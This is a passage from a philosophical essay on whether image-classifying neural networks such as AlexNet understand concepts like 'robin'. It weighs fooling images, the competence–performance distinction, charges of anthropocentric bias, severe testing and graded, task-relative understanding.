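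This defence is reasonable for a network that uses a strange pattern to label photographs correctly, but it works much less well for the static. Colour contrasts in plumage are properties of the bird, whereas a square of static has no robin in it, even by the standard of a creature with quite different eyes. A category that contains both robins and some static might be useful for something, but it is not the category of robins. Buckner allows for such cases. He cites Goh's description of "containments", which mix a useful and robust feature with a useless and fragile one. Buckner compares them to "grue" and says that we may regard them as unwanted artefacts, because a more reliable feature could always replace them.

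### What a system knows and what it does

The psychologist Chaz Firestone thinks that researchers are often too quick to conclude from a strange mistake that a system lacks an ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

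Research on infants suggests that an error doesn't always mean a concept is missing. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float without support, they looked for longer than they did at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They apparently knew something about gravity even though they dropped their toys.

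Sometimes a fairer test confirms the difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but they may have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His vocal tract couldn't explain this failure, so it became more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

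Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give machines human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or use a different task for each so that both tasks test the same thing. The table shows cases he discusses.

| Apparent difference | Change to the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes too small for people to see fool networks | The networks receive pictures through a model of the eye | The changes also mislead people at brief exposures |
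| Networks name objects in meaningless patterns | People have to choose from the network's labels | People agree with the network more often than chance |
| As a patch of a picture shrinks, people's recognition fails suddenly and networks' fades slowly | Researchers select patches for the network | The network's recognition also fails suddenly |
| Networks go by texture and people by shape | The network trains on pictures where texture is no guide | The network goes by shape |
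| People easily judge whether two shapes are the same, and networks do not | None needed, as the task gives people no obvious advantage | The difference remains |

Neural networks' failure to judge whether two shapes are the same is comparable to Nim's failure to learn grammar. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on this task with simple shapes, and all of them stayed at or near chance. For one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network could not do significantly better than chance after a million. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can solve similar problems. Firestone concludes that this difference is probably deep.

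His distinction weakens the argument from error, because a forced choice from 1,000 labels is the sort of constraint that could hide what a system knows. But the distinction can also count against a network. Digit networks that could answer that an image showed none of the digits still labelled most of Goodfellow and colleagues' noise images as digits. These networks had no practice in rejecting anything, but most of the errors remained after researchers removed the forced choice, and people drew their conclusion about Nim from the same pattern.

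The case of texture and shape has a different problem, which is that the network that classified by shape had been trained on new pictures and so no longer had the same knowledge. The infants had no such retraining between the two tests of gravity. Firestone himself says that people who speak only English and fail to understand Mandarin lack the relevant knowledge, although most of them could have learned it. By the same reasoning, retraining shows that networks of this design can learn to classify by shape, but the original network may well have lacked that competence. Defenders of AlexNet need to show that it already had the concept of a robin and that something prevented its answers from reflecting this.

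### A standard that people do not meet

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, Buckner (2021) accuses critics of judging machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". He first described it in research on animals. Scientists have compared children sitting in a familiar carer's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through a plastic screen, and concluded that the chimpanzees were worse at the task. They overlooked the difference in conditions because they assumed that human performance doesn't depend on such help.

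Neural networks are often criticized for needing vast numbers of examples, when a child can learn what something is from one. Buckner replies that whether the child has had only one example depends on how we count. People see motion as continuous at about ten to twelve images a second, and at that rate an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets about 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner suggests that a fair count would give the infant tens of thousands of examples.

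He makes a similar reply about fooling images, drawing on Zhou and Firestone's distinction between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing. Young children and adult chimpanzees also find this distinction difficult, and the engineers never tried to teach it to the machines. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks failing to draw the distinction proves a complete lack of understanding. We wouldn't say that a three-year-old confused by a realistic toy duck has no idea what a duck is. But she has other abilities that justify crediting her with the concept, such as asking where the duck has gone or pretending to be one.

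Buckner also distrusts claims that machines lack "real learning" or "genuine intelligence", because a critic can raise the standard for "real" or "genuine" each time a machine meets it. Buckner is cautious about Firestone's distinction for the related reason that people can describe the same competence differently, depending on what interests them, and then mistake a difference of interest for a dispute about facts.

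The charge of bias is justified when a critic simply assumes that people would never make a network's mistakes, but it is weaker when researchers have tested people. Dujmović and colleagues tested real people instead of imagining an ideal observer, and found that they usually preferred other labels to the network's. Boge adds that Zhou and Firestone, on whom Buckner relies, studied only some adversarial images, and that these were still partly in line with human vision. The agreement they found can't explain the many images on which people and networks disagree.

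Buckner says he is trying to show only that four popular objections fail to show that networks and people are different, not that the two are deeply similar. A sceptic can accept nearly everything he says about bias and still ask for a positive reason to credit AlexNet with a concept.

### What would count as a severe test

Jeffrey Bowers, who worked on the experiments with Dujmović, has made this demand with other colleagues. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), they argued in 2023 that the evidence for human-like object recognition in networks is remarkably weak. Many researchers had inferred that networks recognise objects in a human-like way because they do it about as well as people. Bowers and colleagues reply that a claim deserves credit only if it has passed a severe test, roughly, one it would probably have failed if it were false.

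Accuracy on ordinary photographs is a weak test of whether a network has the concept of a robin. The mislabelling experiment showed that a network can get many photographs right without having learned from the visible objects. This is the strongest part of the sceptic's case because it does not depend on bizarre errors. The sceptic only has to argue that nobody has yet justified the claim that AlexNet understands robins.

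The same principle applies to the errors. By Bayes' rule, an error E changes the odds against a system's having a concept C by the factor

P(E | no C) / P(E | C).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search for static that gets a high score would succeed against 99% of systems that lack the concept. If it would also succeed against 90% of systems that have the concept but must choose from a list, the error is only 1.1 times as likely when the concept is missing, so it is almost no evidence that the concept is missing. If it would succeed against only 5% of systems that have the concept and can answer "none of these", the error is about 20 times as likely when the concept is missing, which is strong evidence.

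Nobody knows the true figures. People are the obvious example of systems with the concept, but no one can run thousands of rounds of the same search on them. The static classified as a robin is therefore poor evidence for the sceptic, despite its fame. Errors that researchers found without a search are much better evidence, because people can take the same test. For example, the CIFAR-10 network was highly confident about blurred noise, and researchers could easily show people such noise and let them answer that it contains nothing. Failures to judge whether two shapes are the same are also good evidence, since people and animals have taken comparable tests.

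Alex the parrot's answers to questions about sameness and difference persuaded Newen and Bartels that he had concepts. The networks that Kim and colleagues trained failed at a simpler version of this task, so one of the best-known reasons for crediting an animal with concepts doesn't apply to them. Their failure doesn't prove that they lacked every concept, since a system might have the concept of a robin without the concept of sameness.

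More recent models have not ended the disagreement. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a set of comments on a book by Buckner, says that even models such as GPT-4o struggle with problems that earlier designs had. GPT-4o's poor results on fake illusions support this. It is less clear that the claim applies to later models such as Sonnet 5.5, whose answers separated appearance from fact.

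### From "unlike people" to "without understanding"

Firestone's article is about whether machines resemble people. In a note, Firestone says that whether machines are truly intelligent or have minds is a separate question. Many arguments about adversarial images conflate the two questions.

A network that classifies pictures differently from people may still understand what they show. Buckner gives the example of bats and dolphins, which may build mental maps of their surroundings from echoes. Insisting that only animals that navigate by sight can have such maps would confuse the human method with the ability itself. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly do badly on the behavioural part of a popular measure of how brain-like a network is, although the child has a human brain. If a difference from adult performance proved a lack of understanding, it would also prove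 that the child lacks understanding.

To show that a network doesn't understand robins, an argument has to name something that understanding requires of any creature, and then show that the network lacks it. Recognising that a robin is a living bird is a good candidate, because being a living bird is a fact about robins and not about human eyesight. Ignoring faint patterns in the pixels is a bad one, since a creature with sharper eyes might use those patterns and know robins better than we do. Defining understanding as recognising things the way people do would make the inference valid, but then "the network doesn't understand robins" would mean only that the network is unlike us, and people would have less reason to care whether it was true.

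Confident labels for static fall between the two. They are wrong by any observer's standard, not just a human one, because the static contains no robin. But they may reveal a fault in how a system recognises robins, and a system with that fault can still know a good deal about them. AlexNet's labels are almost the only evidence of what it knows, which is why its errors look so serious and are so hard to interpret.

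### Understanding by degree and by task

Some of the disagreement would disappear if understanding came in degrees. We could grade it using Räz's distinction, since a system could have most of a concept's extension and a little of its meaning, and then acquire more of either. We could also grade it by task, since Boge defines a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks. AlexNet might have a proxy for "robin" that works for photographs in the style of its training set, fails for static, and plays no role in questions about what robins eat.

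The two suggestions differ in what they imply when a network masters more tasks. On the view that understanding comes in degrees, each new task brings the network closer to full understanding. Boge thinks a proxy differs in kind from a concept, and doubts that a network trained towards one fixed objective could keep enriching what it has learned by connecting it with other concepts. He accepts that attributing concepts to networks could become much easier to defend once they combine several kinds of input. Vision-language models now do this, but his worry about meaningless connections would still apply to a model that describes a person when shown a plain brown square.

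If we grade understanding by task and a single task is enough, then an automatic door understands people as far as opening for them is concerned, and the word "understands" means little. A useful grade has to cover tasks that use the same knowledge in different ways.

Research on people suggests how to choose tests for a missing concept. Patients with Alzheimer's disease appear to lose particular concepts, and Boge cites a review of tests in which they name pictures, sort them, match them to words and give definitions. A patient who fails on an item in one task tends to fail on the same item in the others. This agreement between tasks suggests that the patient has lost the concept. A patient who failed only at naming pictures might instead have trouble with eyesight or with finding words.

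Researchers can't run such a test on AlexNet, which has only one task, but they can run it on a vision-language model. They could ask the model to name robins in photographs, identify a robin from a description, say whether a wooden robin could lay eggs, and describe a square of static that an attacker had altered to get the answer "robin". If the model failed only with the static, the fault would probably lie in how it processes pictures. If it also failed with the description and the wooden robin, but did better with other birds, the case that it lacked the concept of a robin in particular would be much stronger.

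Researchers would need to check such a test before relying on it. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that human tests often rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI systems, which may have memorised the answers. A person who can define a robin well usually knows other things about robins, but a model could have copied the definition from a field guide. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024), which extends Buckner's charge of unfair comparison to language models, warns against the opposite error of demanding more from a model than from a person without good reason. Researchers could guard against both errors by using unpublished questions and giving the same ones to people, including some who know very little about birds.
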